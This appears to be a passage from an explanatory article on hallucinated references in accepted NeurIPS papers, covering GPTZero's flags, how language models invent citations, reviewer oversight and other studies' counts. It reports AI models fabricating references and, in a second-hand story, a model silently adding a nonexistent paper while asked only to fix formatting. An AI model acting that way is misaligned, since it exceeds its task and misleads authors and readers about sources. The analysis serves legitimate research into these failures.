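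Another reference in the same list, which isn't in GPTZero's table, names "Walt Disney Animation Studios" as a co-author and gives the volume twice. Automatically compiled database records often have errors like these, and the authors probably copied both entries from one such database. It may have been Google Scholar, but the reference list alone isn't enough to confirm that.

Databases can pass on false details. *A hallucinated NeurIPS citation propagated into OpenReview and Google Scholar* (Roth, 2026), a short social media post, describes a reference that listed a paper as NeurIPS 2026 before the conference had made its decisions. Roth first called the reference clearly hallucinated, then found the same false detail in the BibTeX entries on OpenReview and Google Scholar. Anyone who downloaded one of those entries would have copied the error without using a language model. İlter found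 a reference that credits a *Nature* article to "Jo, A.", apparently a garbled form of the name of its illustrator, Pawel Jońca.

A third doubtful entry gives four authors, a title and the words "preprint, 2024". The four did write a paper together, but GPTZero couldn't match this title to it. The title may be invented, or it may belong to a manuscript that was not yet online. Shmatko and colleagues warn that searches miss unpublished work. An email to one of the four would probably show whether the manuscript exists.

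The case for a hallucination is stronger for a reference on tensor networks, a way of breaking a very large table of numbers into smaller linked ones. Its three authors match those of a real article, and its title is similar. Researchers often change a paper's title between preprint and publication, so a near match with the right authors is weak evidence by itself. But the reference also places the article in the 2022 volume of the journal *Quantum*, where it did not appear, and a change of title wouldn't explain that. The paper containing this reference also has a second one on the same subject whose title, authors and journal details match nothing, which makes an innocent explanation for the first less likely.

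In the "Mineclip" case, the correction from the AutoSciDACT authors confirms the error but doesn't quite settle its cause. They attribute it to the "generation" of the reference, which could also describe what reference software does. The entry itself is better evidence, because it is very hard to see how anyone could turn "Mine your own view" into "Mineclip: Multimodal neural exploration of clip latents for automatic video annotation" by mistyping or copying the wrong field. GPTZero has left the entry in its table and printed the correction underneath, which seems fair.

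An entry's history can be more informative than its errors. Ansari found that one false reference, to a supposed 2022 paper called "Neuralrgb-d", had already appeared in exactly the same form in a December 2024 preprint. The preprint and the NeurIPS paper are almost certainly two versions of one paper, because both present a method called NFL-BA and their titles are nearly the same. The authors therefore most likely carried the entry over from their own draft, whereas Ansari concluded that a language model had probably learned the error from the preprint and repeated it in the NeurIPS paper. A language model may still have invented the entry in the first place.

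The doubtful cases make little difference to the total. The DeepFM, rendering and "preprint, 2024" entries are each the only one listed for their paper, so removing all three would reduce the count from 51 papers to 48, or 0.99% of those scanned. The doubtful cases matter much more to the three papers' authors, whom GPTZero has publicly linked to AI-generated references.

Running the same check on NeurIPS papers from before ChatGPT, with a reviewer who doesn't know each paper's year, would help show how often people make such errors without AI. Almost any "vibe citation" in those papers would be a human mistake or a database error. GPTZero hasn't reported such a test. Cui told The Decoder that wrong references existed before AI and have become more frequent, but didn't give figures.

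### What the public list allows

GPTZero had a commercial interest in the result, and its own staff decided which flags to uphold. Its claim to offer the only tool of its kind is wrong, since Li and colleagues list five others that date from 2024.

The public table allows some outside scrutiny. It often links to the closest real work, so a sceptic can repeat a search in a few minutes, and researchers can object if their paper is listed, as the AutoSciDACT team did. GPTZero also has a strong reason to leave out its weakest cases, because it names the papers in public.

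Outsiders can't check the flags the reviewer dismissed, or confirm from the table that the software catches 99 out of 100 flawed references. To test that rate, someone would have to check the references GPTZero passed as genuine, either by hand or with a separate tool such as RefChecker, which Russinovich used for a larger count.

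## How did the false references get into accepted papers?

Most of the false references probably came from authors who used a language model on their bibliography and didn't look up the result. Reviewers had little reason to check the references. Reviewers may never have seen some of the false ones, because authors could still change their reference lists after acceptance. GPTZero had only the finished papers, so its report can't establish how any particular entry got there, but some entries contain good clues.

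### How a language model writes a reference

A language model predicts what comes next in a text, so it tends to follow one author's name with another, and a title with a journal or conference and then a year. Models learn these patterns very well because they occur in millions of reference lists. But the patterns don't determine who wrote a particular paper, and a model that hasn't learned that fact can still add a plausible name.

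One entry in the table by Shmatko and colleagues cites a real paper about training neural networks and correctly lists K. A. Sankararaman as the first author. The other four people listed, starting with "S. Sankararaman", had nothing to do with the paper. Another entry lists its authors as Xiang Zhang, Xuehai Wei, Xian Zhang and Xue Zhang. In both cases, the later names look like variations on the earlier ones.

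Some of the false references have arXiv numbers or DOIs that look plausible but are wrong. An arXiv number begins with the year and month a paper appeared. In 17 of the 19 arXiv numbers in the table, the year matches the rest of the entry, but 13 of the 19 lead to a different paper. One false DOI has the publisher's real prefix, the journal's abbreviation and the same year as the entry, followed by seven digits ending in 1234.

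### Facts that appear only once

Developers first pretrain a language model to imitate an enormous collection of text, then adjust it in post-training to be more useful and, often, to hallucinate less. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable and that the usual tests then discourage developers from removing them. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

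"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives an example that is very close to a request for a reference. In May 2025, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, which is from 2001. Each gave a different wrong title, plausible for a computer scientist, and a wrong year (2002, 2005 and 2007, respectively). Three answers are far too few to estimate an error rate, and newer models have since replaced all three.

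To explain such errors, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a simpler task, a true-or-false quiz. Half of the statements in the quiz are true, and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz, because it gives every possible statement a probability. A statement counts as "true" if its probability is above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues then prove that:

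error rate ≥ (2 × quiz error rate) − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's own statements that are false. V is the number of true statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. The last term, δ (delta), is the difference between how often the model makes the statements above the cutoff and how often they occur in real text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, since the purpose of that stage is to match real text.

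Birthdays are a good example because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts. Suppose a model writes about the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often. It has learned 800 of the birthdays and picks a random date for each of the other 200.

In the quiz, this model rejects every false birthday and accepts the 800 true ones it has learned. It also rejects the other 200 true ones, because its guesses are spread too thinly for any single date to pass the cutoff. It therefore gets a fifth of the true statements wrong, which is a tenth of the whole quiz. There are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so V/E is about 0.003. The model mentions the 800 learned birthdays exactly as often as it should, so δ is zero:

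(2 × 0.10) − 0.003 − 0 = 0.197

At least 19.7% of the birthdays it writes must be false. In this example, 19.9% are false, because nearly all of the 200 random guesses are wrong.

A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would imitate real text poorly, because real text often mentions birthdays, and so δ would be large.

Nobody knows how many facts a model has failed to learn, but researchers can estimate the number. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This follows from an old statistical method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If one in five of a birdwatcher's sightings is the only sighting of its species, then roughly one in five future sightings will probably be of a species the birdwatcher hasn't seen before. Likewise,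 if many facts appear only once in the training text, many others probably don't appear at all.

It is less clear how well this explains false references. Kalai and Vempala made an earlier form of the argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which begins with references to non-existent articles as an example of the problem. But they also write that there is no statistical reason for pretraining to produce false references, because publications tend to appear in the training text more than once. The argument from single appearances does explain mistakes about a new preprint that hardly anyone has cited, and perhaps about details such as page numbers, which many reference lists leave out, but it doesn't explain mistakes about famous papers.

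GPTZero's table also contains some of those. Gaussian splatting, a very popular method for turning photographs into 3D scenes, was introduced by Bernhard Kerbl and three colleagues in a graphics journal in 2023. One listed entry cites "Efficient 3d gaussian splatting for real-time neural rendering", by "Bernd Kerbl, Thomas Müller, and Paolo Favaro", from a 2022 computer vision conference. A model had plenty of chances to learn the right details. The formula gives only a minimum error rate, so it allows for errors like this one, and Kalai and colleagues also expect errors wherever a model is too crude for what it has to learn. Better models should make fewer of these errors.

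### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know something, and Kalai and colleagues agree that it reduces some kinds of hallucination. They blame the rest on benchmarks, the standard sets of questions developers use to compare their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a test includes 100 questions that a model has only a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly. If the model guesses every time, it will earn about 10 points and give about 90 false answers, while answering "I don't know" will earn it nothing. A student would guess, and developers who want a high score will end up with a model that guesses too. If the test took away a point for each wrong answer, guessing would score about minus 80.

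Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main benchmarks to stop penalising "I don't know". They don't think adding a few special tests for hallucination would be enough, because the guessing model would still score higher on all the others.

Their argument about incentives fits requests for references very well, though it's hard to say how much of the problem incentives account for. An author may ask a model for three papers that demonstrate some effect when no such papers exist. The correct answer is that there are none, but a model whose training favoured complete answers may well produce three anyway.

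A model with web search can copy a paper's details from a web page, so it has much less need to guess. But the model has to use the search, and none of the three chatbots searched the web for Kalai's dissertation. Kalai and colleagues' analysis also covers models that search, which can still guess when they find nothing useful. GPTZero's table doesn't record which models the NeurIPS authors used, or whether those models searched.

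### From the model to the bibliography

The most obvious route is to ask a language model for supporting literature. A listed paper on decision-making with "heavy-tailed" rewards, where extreme outcomes are unusually common, has two false references, one about delays in computer networks and one about responses to online adverts. Both sound like sources for an introductory remark that heavy tails occur in many fields. Another paper has false references about language models in law and in finance, each attributed to a journal that doesn't exist. These also look like support for a sentence the author had already written.

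The NeurIPS board suggested a more innocent explanation in its statement to Goldman. An author might give a model a partial description of a paper and ask it for the BibTeX. Here the author has a real paper in mind and wants to avoid typing out the details. If the model hasn't learned those details and doesn't look them up, it may invent whatever the description left out.

About a dozen entries fit this explanation, because GPTZero found a real work with the same title for each. One has the correct title of a paper on WebVoyager, a system that uses websites on a person's behalf, but lists the authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith" and gives an arXiv number ending in 00001. However, a model can also produce a real title and get the rest wrong, so a correct title doesn't prove that the citing author knew the paper.

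A model can even add false references to a list that was correct. In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a blog post about the NeurIPS finding, Jessica Hullman describes a friend who was rushing to meet a deadline. The friend gave a model the full, correct references for a paper and asked it to fix minor formatting. The friend discovered only after submitting that the model had added a nonexistent paper, which listed the friend as an author alongside some renowned researchers.

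This is a single second-hand story, but it's plausible. When somebody pastes a reference list into a chatbot and asks for a corrected version, the model usually rewrites the whole list. It can make a new mistake in any entry, and it can add an extra reference at the end because another entry is a likely continuation of the list.

One commenter on the post compares this with the time a human copy editor introduced a major error into the second sentence of the commenter's paper. The commenter and a co-author missed it because they didn't read the edited version carefully, and people tend to read what they meant to write. The commenter recommends asking a program for a list of suggested changes and making them one at a time. That would have prevented the error in Hullman's story, because the friend would have had to add the invented paper by hand.

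Placeholders can come from a person or a model. People often type "to be updated" while drafting, intending to return to it, and a model may write "Firstname Lastname" when it has no name to give. In one case the dates suggest a model. The paper on simulated robots with two "Firstname Lastname" entries cites a work called "Robotslang" as due to appear in 2024, but this seems to be an article from 2020. An author who knew the article would be unlikely to call it forthcoming.

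Some authors may even have used a program that writes whole research papers. Shmatko and colleagues include a chart showing that such open-source programs are becoming more popular. They connect bumps in April and September 2025 to the NeurIPS and ICLR deadlines. The chart is weak evidence about the listed papers, because it doesn't link any of them to such a program.

People disagree about which route is most common. Raghu, another commenter on Hullman's post, thinks accidents during editing are extremely rare and that in the vast majority of cases the authors told a model to write some text and provide references. A third commenter suspects that many authors regard references as a formality and are happy to delegate them. In health research, for instance, papers routinely cite a study to establish that a disease is bad.

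Slightly more than half of the entries in the table have no recognisable source, which gives Raghu some support. But the "Mineclip" case shows that a model can garble a real reference so badly that nobody could identify the original without the authors' help. Some entries that look entirely invented may therefore have begun as real papers that the authors knew.

### The NFL-BA paper and its earlier drafts

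Authors also reuse their own reference lists, so a false entry can survive from one draft to the next. This almost certainly happened with NFL-BA, a method for locating a moving camera with an attached lamp, for example during an endoscopy. GPTZero lists two false references in the NeurIPS paper, one of which, "Neuralrgb-d", was already in a December 2024 preprint. Ansari instead attributes the repetition to a language model trained on the preprint, and calls this "contamination inheritance".

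The preprint, originally titled "NFL-BA: Improving endoscopic SLAM with near-field light bundle adjustment" (Dunn Beltran, Rho and colleagues, 2024), is an earlier version of the same paper. (SLAM is the task of mapping a place while tracking your own position in it.) Later versions of the preprint have the same arXiv number and authors, and their title exactly matches the NeurIPS paper's. The authors already had the false entry in their own files, so they didn't need a model to generate it again.

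Ansari's explanation would also require an unlikely series of events. A developer would have had to train a model on the preprint and release it in the roughly ten months between the preprint and the final version. The model would then have had to reproduce the entry exactly, including all six invented authors, for the same people who had posted it. If the entry appeared only in that preprint, it is the kind of rare detail that Kalai and colleagues expect models not to learn.

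A model would be more likely to reproduce a false reference that dozens of papers had copied, because the reference would appear many times in its training data. So contamination inheritance may well happen, but Ansari identifies only one case, the NFL-BA entry, and it isn't convincing.

The false entry is probably a garbled reference to a real paper, "Neural RGB-D surface reconstruction", by Dejan Azinović and colleagues. A version of the preprint with the new title cites this paper, which has almost the same short name as the false entry and comes from the same conference in the same year. Ansari, however, uses the entry as an example of total fabrication.

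Another mistake in the preprint makes that more likely. A version that contains the false entry also cites NICE-SLAM, a well-known mapping system, and credits it to "A. Zhu" and five other people. The real first author is Zihan Zhu, and none of the other five names belongs to a real co-author. Yet Dunn Beltran and colleagues knew NICE-SLAM well, because they used it in their experiments. The board's explanation, that they knew which paper they wanted and let a tool fill in the rest, fits this mistake better than the idea that they had never seen the work they were citing.

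The first version also has an entry with "Other authors" in the author list and "zz–aa" as its page numbers, so somebody had already left a template unfinished. But it doesn't contain the second false reference on GPTZero's list, "Airslam: Illumination-invariant hybrid slam". The authors must have added that one later, so reusing an old list can explain only one of the two false references.

### Why reviewers missed them

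Reviewers had instructions to flag hallucinations, but the review form didn't prompt them to look for any, and its question about originality directs attention to missing references instead. To judge whether a paper cites the relevant earlier work, a reviewer thinks of the papers that should be in the reference list and checks for them. A reviewer can do that carefully without noticing that the list also includes a paper that doesn't exist.

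Checking every reference would take reviewers a long time. If each paper has 50 references, a reviewer with three papers would have to look up 150. At two minutes each, that is five hours of unpaid work that would not help the reviewer judge the methods or results. Other reviewers of the same papers would repeat the same searches.

The conference has also grown quickly. Goldman reports that main-track submissions rose from 12,343 in 2023 to 15,671 in 2024 and 21,575 in 2025, an increase of 75% in two years. GPTZero's figure for growth since 2020 is wrong, probably because the company confused a ratio with an increase. The 2025 total is 228% of the 2020 total, which is an increase of 128%.

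Growth in submissions may affect how well reviewers know the subject more than it affects each reviewer's workload, because the organisers also recruit more reviewers. In their account of the 2025 process, the NeurIPS program chairs wrote that the existing pool of reviewers may not be qualified for some of the newer topics, and that even experienced reviewers may struggle with them.

The chairs had also relied less on bidding, in which reviewers say which papers they would like to review, and more on automatic matching, because some people had abused bidding to review their friends' work. The chairs said this probably made the reviews less consistent in other ways. Specialists know most of the papers in their own narrow field, so an unfamiliar title there would make them curious, but nearly every title outside that field is unfamiliar to them, so a false one is less likely to stand out.

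The chairs also noticed signs that reviewers were tired. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end a long exchange with the authors, then stayed silent or critical when discussing the paper privately with the area chair. In 11 cases, the conference rejected papers because one of the authors had been grossly negligent as a reviewer. Neither observation is about references, but people who are struggling to finish their reviews are unlikely to spend long looking up citations.

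Ansari suggests that hurried reviewers rely on three quick checks: whether the title suits the subject, whether the link works, and whether the names or the conference are familiar. A false reference can pass any of these. Ansari inferred this from the entries themselves and didn't ask any reviewers, so it is only a reasonable guess about their behaviour.

The check on links can't explain much, because most of the entries had no working link. Only 16 of the 100 have a complete arXiv number, and at least four of the DOIs in the table are fake. Plausible titles are a better explanation, because nearly all of the entries have one. But the simplest explanation is that most reviewers didn't examine the reference lists at all. Anyone who read the list attentively would have noticed "Firstname Lastname" if it was there during review.

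GPTZero's list also can't show how often reviewers fail, because it covers only accepted papers. Reviewers may have spotted false references in some of the roughly 16,000 papers that the conference rejected, or pointed out others that authors removed from accepted papers before publication.

### Were the false references there during review?

Ansari and GPTZero both assume that the false references were in the versions the reviewers read. That is likely for many of the entries, but authors prepared their camera-ready versions after the decisions, with an extra page available and nobody assigned to review the changes. Reviewers often ask for more discussion of related work, and an author who added a paragraph in October to satisfy such a request could easily have added a false reference with it. Hullman's story shows that last-minute formatting can also introduce false references.

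The dates in the entries don't show whether the false references were added before or after review, because none is clearly later than the submission deadline of 15 May. The most recent entry is a false reference to a paper at ICLR 2025, which took place in April. The NFL-BA drafts help with only one entry. "Neuralrgb-d" was in the authors' list five months before the deadline, so it was probably in the submitted paper too. "Airslam" could have been added before or after the review.

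Comparing a paper's submitted PDF with the published one would show whether its false references were there during review. This isn't in doubt for the ICLR scan, because GPTZero checked those papers while they were still under review. GPTZero wrote that three to five reviewers had missed each of the false references it found there. Reviewers do overlook such references, then, and they probably overlooked many of those at NeurIPS too.

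## How common are hallucinated references when others count them?

Other researchers' counts suggest that GPTZero listed only a fraction of the affected NeurIPS papers. A second scan of the same conference found that about 5% of papers had at least two likely hallucinated references, compared with 0.6% in GPTZero's table. Elsewhere, the share of affected papers ranges from less than 0.4% in biomedicine to almost 4% at one AI conference, and it has risen steeply.

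### A second scan of NeurIPS

The closest comparison is *Phantom References*, which Russinovich, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and Ahmed Salem released in July 2026. They checked the camera-ready versions of papers accepted at three machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML) and at USENIX Security, a computer security conference.

They count a reference as hallucinated only if the cited work doesn't exist or the author list is substantially wrong. They don't count wrong years or venues, small variations in names, or citations of preprints that have since come out in a journal.

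The team did this with RefChecker, a free program it built. In the program's documentation, *RefChecker*, Russinovich explains that the current version first extracts a paper's references, preferably with a language model, then looks each one up in up to five databases of academic papers. Russinovich warns that one older model, GPT-4o, may hallucinate DOIs during extraction.

Fixed rules then pick out the suspicious references. RefChecker flags a reference for a closer look if:

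- none of the databases has it
- it lists three or more authors, and fewer than 60% of them match a known paper
- its DOI or arXiv number leads to a different paper
- its web address is broken or leads to a different paper

In GPTZero's entry for "Fast inference from transformers via speculative decoding", for example, only one of the three surnames is right (33%), so RefChecker would flag it. The rule applies only to the listed authors, so leaving out a real author doesn't trigger it.

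In the second stage, a language model searches the web for each flagged reference and has to find a page devoted to the cited work. A listing in another paper's references isn't enough, which is sensible because authors copy false references from each other.

If the model classifies the work as probably real, RefChecker compares the cited title, authors and year with what the model found. It clears the reference if they match well and keeps it on the list as an error if large differences remain. Each suspicious reference gets one of three verdicts: a hallucination is likely, uncertain or unlikely.

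In the documentation's example of the last verdict, a reference to a famous image recognition paper gives the first author as Jian He instead of Kaiming He but gets the other three authors right. RefChecker reports the wrong name but rates a hallucination as unlikely. GPTZero could well have counted this reference, because its definition includes first names that a model guessed from an initial.

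With this method, Russinovich's team found that usually fewer than 1% of references were hallucinated. But in 2025, roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security had at least two likely hallucinated references. That figure covers only references that look like academic papers, so it excludes dead links to blog posts. Some papers had five or more likely hallucinated references, and the team also found some in award-winning papers. At several of the conferences, the rate rose after ChatGPT was released.

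One scan of a whole conference cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price, checking all 5,290 papers in the NeurIPS 2025 main track would cost about $210, and checking every valid submission would cost about $860.

### Why is GPTZero's count so much lower?

GPTZero's table lists 29 papers with at least two hallucinated references. One in twenty of the papers it scanned would be about 242 papers, roughly eight times as many.

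One likely reason is that GPTZero published only some of the "100s" of hallucinated references it reported finding. If 242 papers had at least two each, the total would be at least 484, which is consistent with "100s". The two scans may therefore have found similar numbers, but outsiders can't confirm that without the unpublished entries.

Unpublished references in the 51 listed papers can't explain the gap by themselves. Even if every listed paper had two or more hallucinated references, the share would rise only to 1.05%, still almost five times lower than one in twenty. To close the gap, there would have to be nearly 200 more such papers that GPTZero either found but didn't name or missed.

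The difference in definitions explains little of the gap between the counts. GPTZero counts invented venues and guessed first names, which Russinovich's team leaves out, so the difference should mostly have led GPTZero to find more. The two definitions probably cover many of the same references. When Neralla and colleagues ran GPTZero's 100 entries through their own checker, it flagged 94, overwhelmingly because the listed authors didn't match any real paper with a similar title. Russinovich's team would count most references of that kind too.

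GPTZero's definition is narrower in one respect, because it excludes any error that a person could plausibly have made, whereas Russinovich's team excludes only particular kinds of ordinary error. An author who pasted the wrong list of names into a BibTeX entry could therefore add to the Russinovich count but not to GPTZero's. Many authors would have to make such mistakes to account for 200 papers, though.

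The remaining possibility is that some of the "likely" hallucinations are genuine references. A GPTZero employee confirmed each entry in its table, but a "likely" verdict from RefChecker is a program's judgement. Even a low error rate could matter. Suppose that every paper has 50 genuine references and that RefChecker's mistakes fall on them at random:

| Genuine references wrongly rated "likely" | Papers with at least two such mistakes |
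|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.7% | 4.8% |

Requiring two hallucinated references instead of one protects well against false positives if the program makes very few mistakes. But an error rate of 0.7% could produce almost the whole result even if none of the references were hallucinated. Mistakes also tend to cluster, so an even lower rate might be enough. If a program misreads one entry because of how the list is laid out, it will probably misread others in the same list.

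Errors of that kind produced most of İlter's withdrawn 17%. RefChecker is much less prone to them because its web search should find most genuine references that the databases lack. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, which compares five such tools, notes that RefChecker can also read an author's original source files. However, many published papers are available only as PDFs.

Of these explanations, only incomplete publication has direct support from GPTZero's report. False positives may also account for some of the difference. But when people checked every case in a count from related conferences, the rate was still well above GPTZero's 1%.

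### Two counts that people checked by hand

*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) studied ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on how computers process language. It extracted 741,656 references from all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings, including workshop papers.

Nobody could check that many by hand, so they narrowed them down. They kept the references that mentioned arXiv or one of the ACL conferences, and searched for each title in several databases. To allow for small mistakes, they scored the similarity between two titles as:

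similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits ÷ length of the longer title)

A reference became a candidate if no title in the databases had a similarity score of at least 0.9 with the cited title. For example, "Deep leaning" is one edit away from "Deep learning", which has 13 characters including the space. The similarity is 1 − 1/13, or about 0.92, so that typing error alone would not make the reference a candidate.

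A reference with the right title and invented authors would also pass with a perfect score. GPTZero's example of a hallucinated reference, which credits "Deep learning" to Samuel LeCun Jackson, would not have become a candidate. This is one good reason to agree with Sakai and colleagues that their result is a lower bound.

The search produced 4,104 candidates in 2,950 papers, and the researchers checked the candidates by hand. They classed a reference as hallucinated if they couldn't find a matching paper, or if the closest one differed in at least two important details, such as the title and the authors. Once they confirmed a hallucinated reference in a paper, they moved on to the next paper, so they counted affected papers rather than hallucinated references.

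They found 20 affected papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, an increase from 0.28% to 2.59%. More than half of the affected 2025 papers came from EMNLP, the last of that year's three meetings, where the rate reached 3.70%. The rate at EMNLP was 5.26% in workshops, which are generally easier to get into, and 3.32% in the main conference (60 of 1,809 papers). The main-conference rate at ACL, earlier that year, was 0.82%.

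The EMNLP figure is about three times GPTZero's for NeurIPS, even though Sakai and colleagues checked only some references and missed hallucinated ones with real titles. The conferences cover different parts of AI, so their true rates may differ. Still, if 3.32% of main-conference papers at EMNLP had a confirmed hallucinated reference, a true rate of several per cent at NeurIPS would not be surprising.

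Their hand check also gives an idea of how far to trust a flag:

| Candidates in the paper | Papers | Papers with a confirmed hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,256 | 123 (5%) |
| 2 | 526 | 76 (14%) |
| 3 | 91 | 37 (41%) |
| 4 | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| 5 to 8 | 39 | 32 (82%) |
| 9 or more | 10 | 10 (100%) |

Most papers with two unmatched titles turned out to be fine. RefChecker's flags should be far more reliable than unmatched titles, because it searches the web before deciding. But the table shows why many flags in one paper are much stronger evidence than one or two. It also shows that ignoring single flags would mean missing many affected papers, since 123 of the 295 had only one candidate.

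The second count checked by hand is in *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027). It draws on 5,225 papers on computing education published since 2021, with 113,588 references in total. The papers came from the digital library of the ACM, a large society for computer scientists that is unrelated to the ACL.

The researchers first tried to match each reference to a paper in the ACM library. When they found a match, a program compared the two author lists and flagged 1,278 references where the lists seemed to differ. The researchers then removed bad matches and examined the remaining 828.

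In 229 of those cases, the paper's printed reference was correct and the ACM's database record was wrong. Anyone relying on the database alone would have blamed the paper's authors for the database's mistakes. Another 225 had real errors in the author list, most often missing names. One reference credits a brain-imaging study of programmers to four of its six authors, leaving out the second and third. Checkers that treat every faulty author list as a hallucination would count many references like this one.

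The researchers added those 225 to another 239 references that seemed to cite computing-education papers but whose titles they couldn't match, making 464 candidates. They searched for each one by hand, and a second person checked those that seemed not to exist. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained details that were demonstrably false. Of the 464, 30 met that standard, and they came from 14 papers, all from the most recent years.

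At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, a leading conference in computer science education, hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. In 2026, 2.3% of the papers contained at least one.

The total of 30 is certainly too low. The ACM library had no match for 73,968 of the references, often because another publisher had produced the work. The team examined only the 904 of these that appeared to cite a computing-education venue, so they would have missed a made-up article attributed to a psychology journal.

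### Counting across millions of papers

Two much larger studies estimate how common hallucinated references are across whole collections of papers, without checking every case by hand. One of the collections appears in both studies.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references from about 2.5 million papers dating from January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (mainly social science and law) and a random tenth of PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles.

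They looked only for titles that don't exist, and gave each reference several chances to match:

1. They searched for the title in an index built from two large databases. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. A language model removed entries that probably weren't academic works, such as news articles, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search, which brought the figure down to 1.54%.
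4. They searched Google Scholar for the rest. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar had a clear record of the work, or if several papers cited the same title.

The last rule rescues obscure but genuine works. It also means that a false reference counts as genuine once enough people have copied it.

Some real references still fail all four steps, so Zhao and colleagues don't count every unmatched reference as a hallucination. They treat the rate of unmatched references from before language models became popular as the normal level of error, and count only the excess. If 4 in every 1,000 references normally go unmatched and the number later rises to 10, they would estimate that 6 per 1,000 are hallucinated, although nobody can tell which 6.

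The unmatched rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose. By August 2025, the estimated share of hallucinated references was:

| Library | Share of references | Estimated number in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 hallucinated references appeared in papers in the four libraries in 2025. The data stop in August, so the total depends on the trend having continued for the rest of the year. Nearly two thirds of the August number comes from PubMed Central, where the researchers must have scaled up from their one-tenth sample.

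The other large study is an audit of biomedical papers led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, which *The Lancet* published in May 2026. In an interview with 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, Topaz said the idea came from almost publishing a fake reference. Topaz had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked the references, but a journal editor questioned one that the chatbot had added, and the article didn't exist.

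The audit covered 2,471,758 open-access papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the team's program looked up the identifier in each reference and compared the work it belonged to with the details in the reference. If they didn't match, and the reference passed several filters against false alarms, the program searched four databases for the cited work. It classed the reference as fabricated if none of them had it. If one did, the team counted the reference as an ordinary error, since it cited a real work with the wrong identifier.

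ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that the team verified 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Some papers had several, so Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also gives the proportion of papers with at least one: one in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

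About 91% of the references the program classed as fabricated really were, so around 360 of the 4,046 would be mistakes. That is far too few to explain a fourteenfold increase, unless the program made far more mistakes on recent papers than on older ones.

The two studies' figures for PubMed Central are very different. Zhao and colleagues estimate that its papers gained 8,140 hallucinated references in one month, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Topaz's team checked about 39 references per paper, so even their rate for early 2026 works out to only 0.014% of references. Zhao and colleagues' rate for the previous August is almost 19 times higher.

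The main reason is probably that Topaz's team could check only references with a PubMed identifier, a limitation that Practical Neurology also reports. A nonexistent article has no identifier, so the audit could catch a reference to one only if it gave another article's identifier. Only a quarter of the entries in GPTZero's table have an arXiv number, DOI or web address. If false references in medicine are similar, the audit would have missed at least three quarters of them.

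Even then, the two figures would differ by a factor of four or five. Topaz's team didn't estimate how many fabricated references its program missed, and the filters against false alarms presumably removed some fabricated references too. Zhao and colleagues' excess may include genuine references that have become harder to match for other reasons. The true rate for PubMed Central is probably somewhere between the two figures.

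### Who cites them, and who gets the credit?

The large studies also suggest that hallucinated references are spread thinly across many papers, rather than coming mainly from a few people who let a machine write everything. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points over the period, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the other three libraries. It also fits GPTZero's table, where 47 of the 51 papers have only one or two entries.

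However, Topaz told 林 about an extreme case, a 2025 paper in a cancer journal in which 18 of the 30 references the team could check were fabricated. The same two authors also appeared on 11 papers in one journal in a single year, on several unrelated subjects. Those papers had 15 fabricated references in total. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Reviews cite more works, which would produce some difference even if their authors were just as careful.

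To study the authors, Zhao and colleagues had to get round the problem that they didn't know which references were hallucinated. They gave each unmatched reference two probabilities, p that a language model invented it and q that it was an ordinary failure to match. The two add up to 1, and both are zero for a matched reference. They then fitted this equation:

y = α + γ + δ + βp + θq + ε

Here y is the quantity they compare, such as the number of papers an author had published before. γ and δ adjust for the field and the date, α is a constant, and ε covers everything left over. They want to estimate β, the difference in y associated with hallucinated references.

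In the earlier example, where unmatched references rose from 4 to 10 per 1,000, an unmatched reference from the later period would have p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, and one from before language models would have p = 0 and q = 1. The older references therefore show what kind of author makes ordinary errors (θ), and β captures any further difference in the newer ones. This works only if the same kind of author still makes ordinary errors.

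On arXiv, last authors on papers with hallucinated references had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on similar papers without them. The gap was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. Hallucinated references were also much less common in papers with many authors. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice a false title, and a larger team has more people who might notice it.

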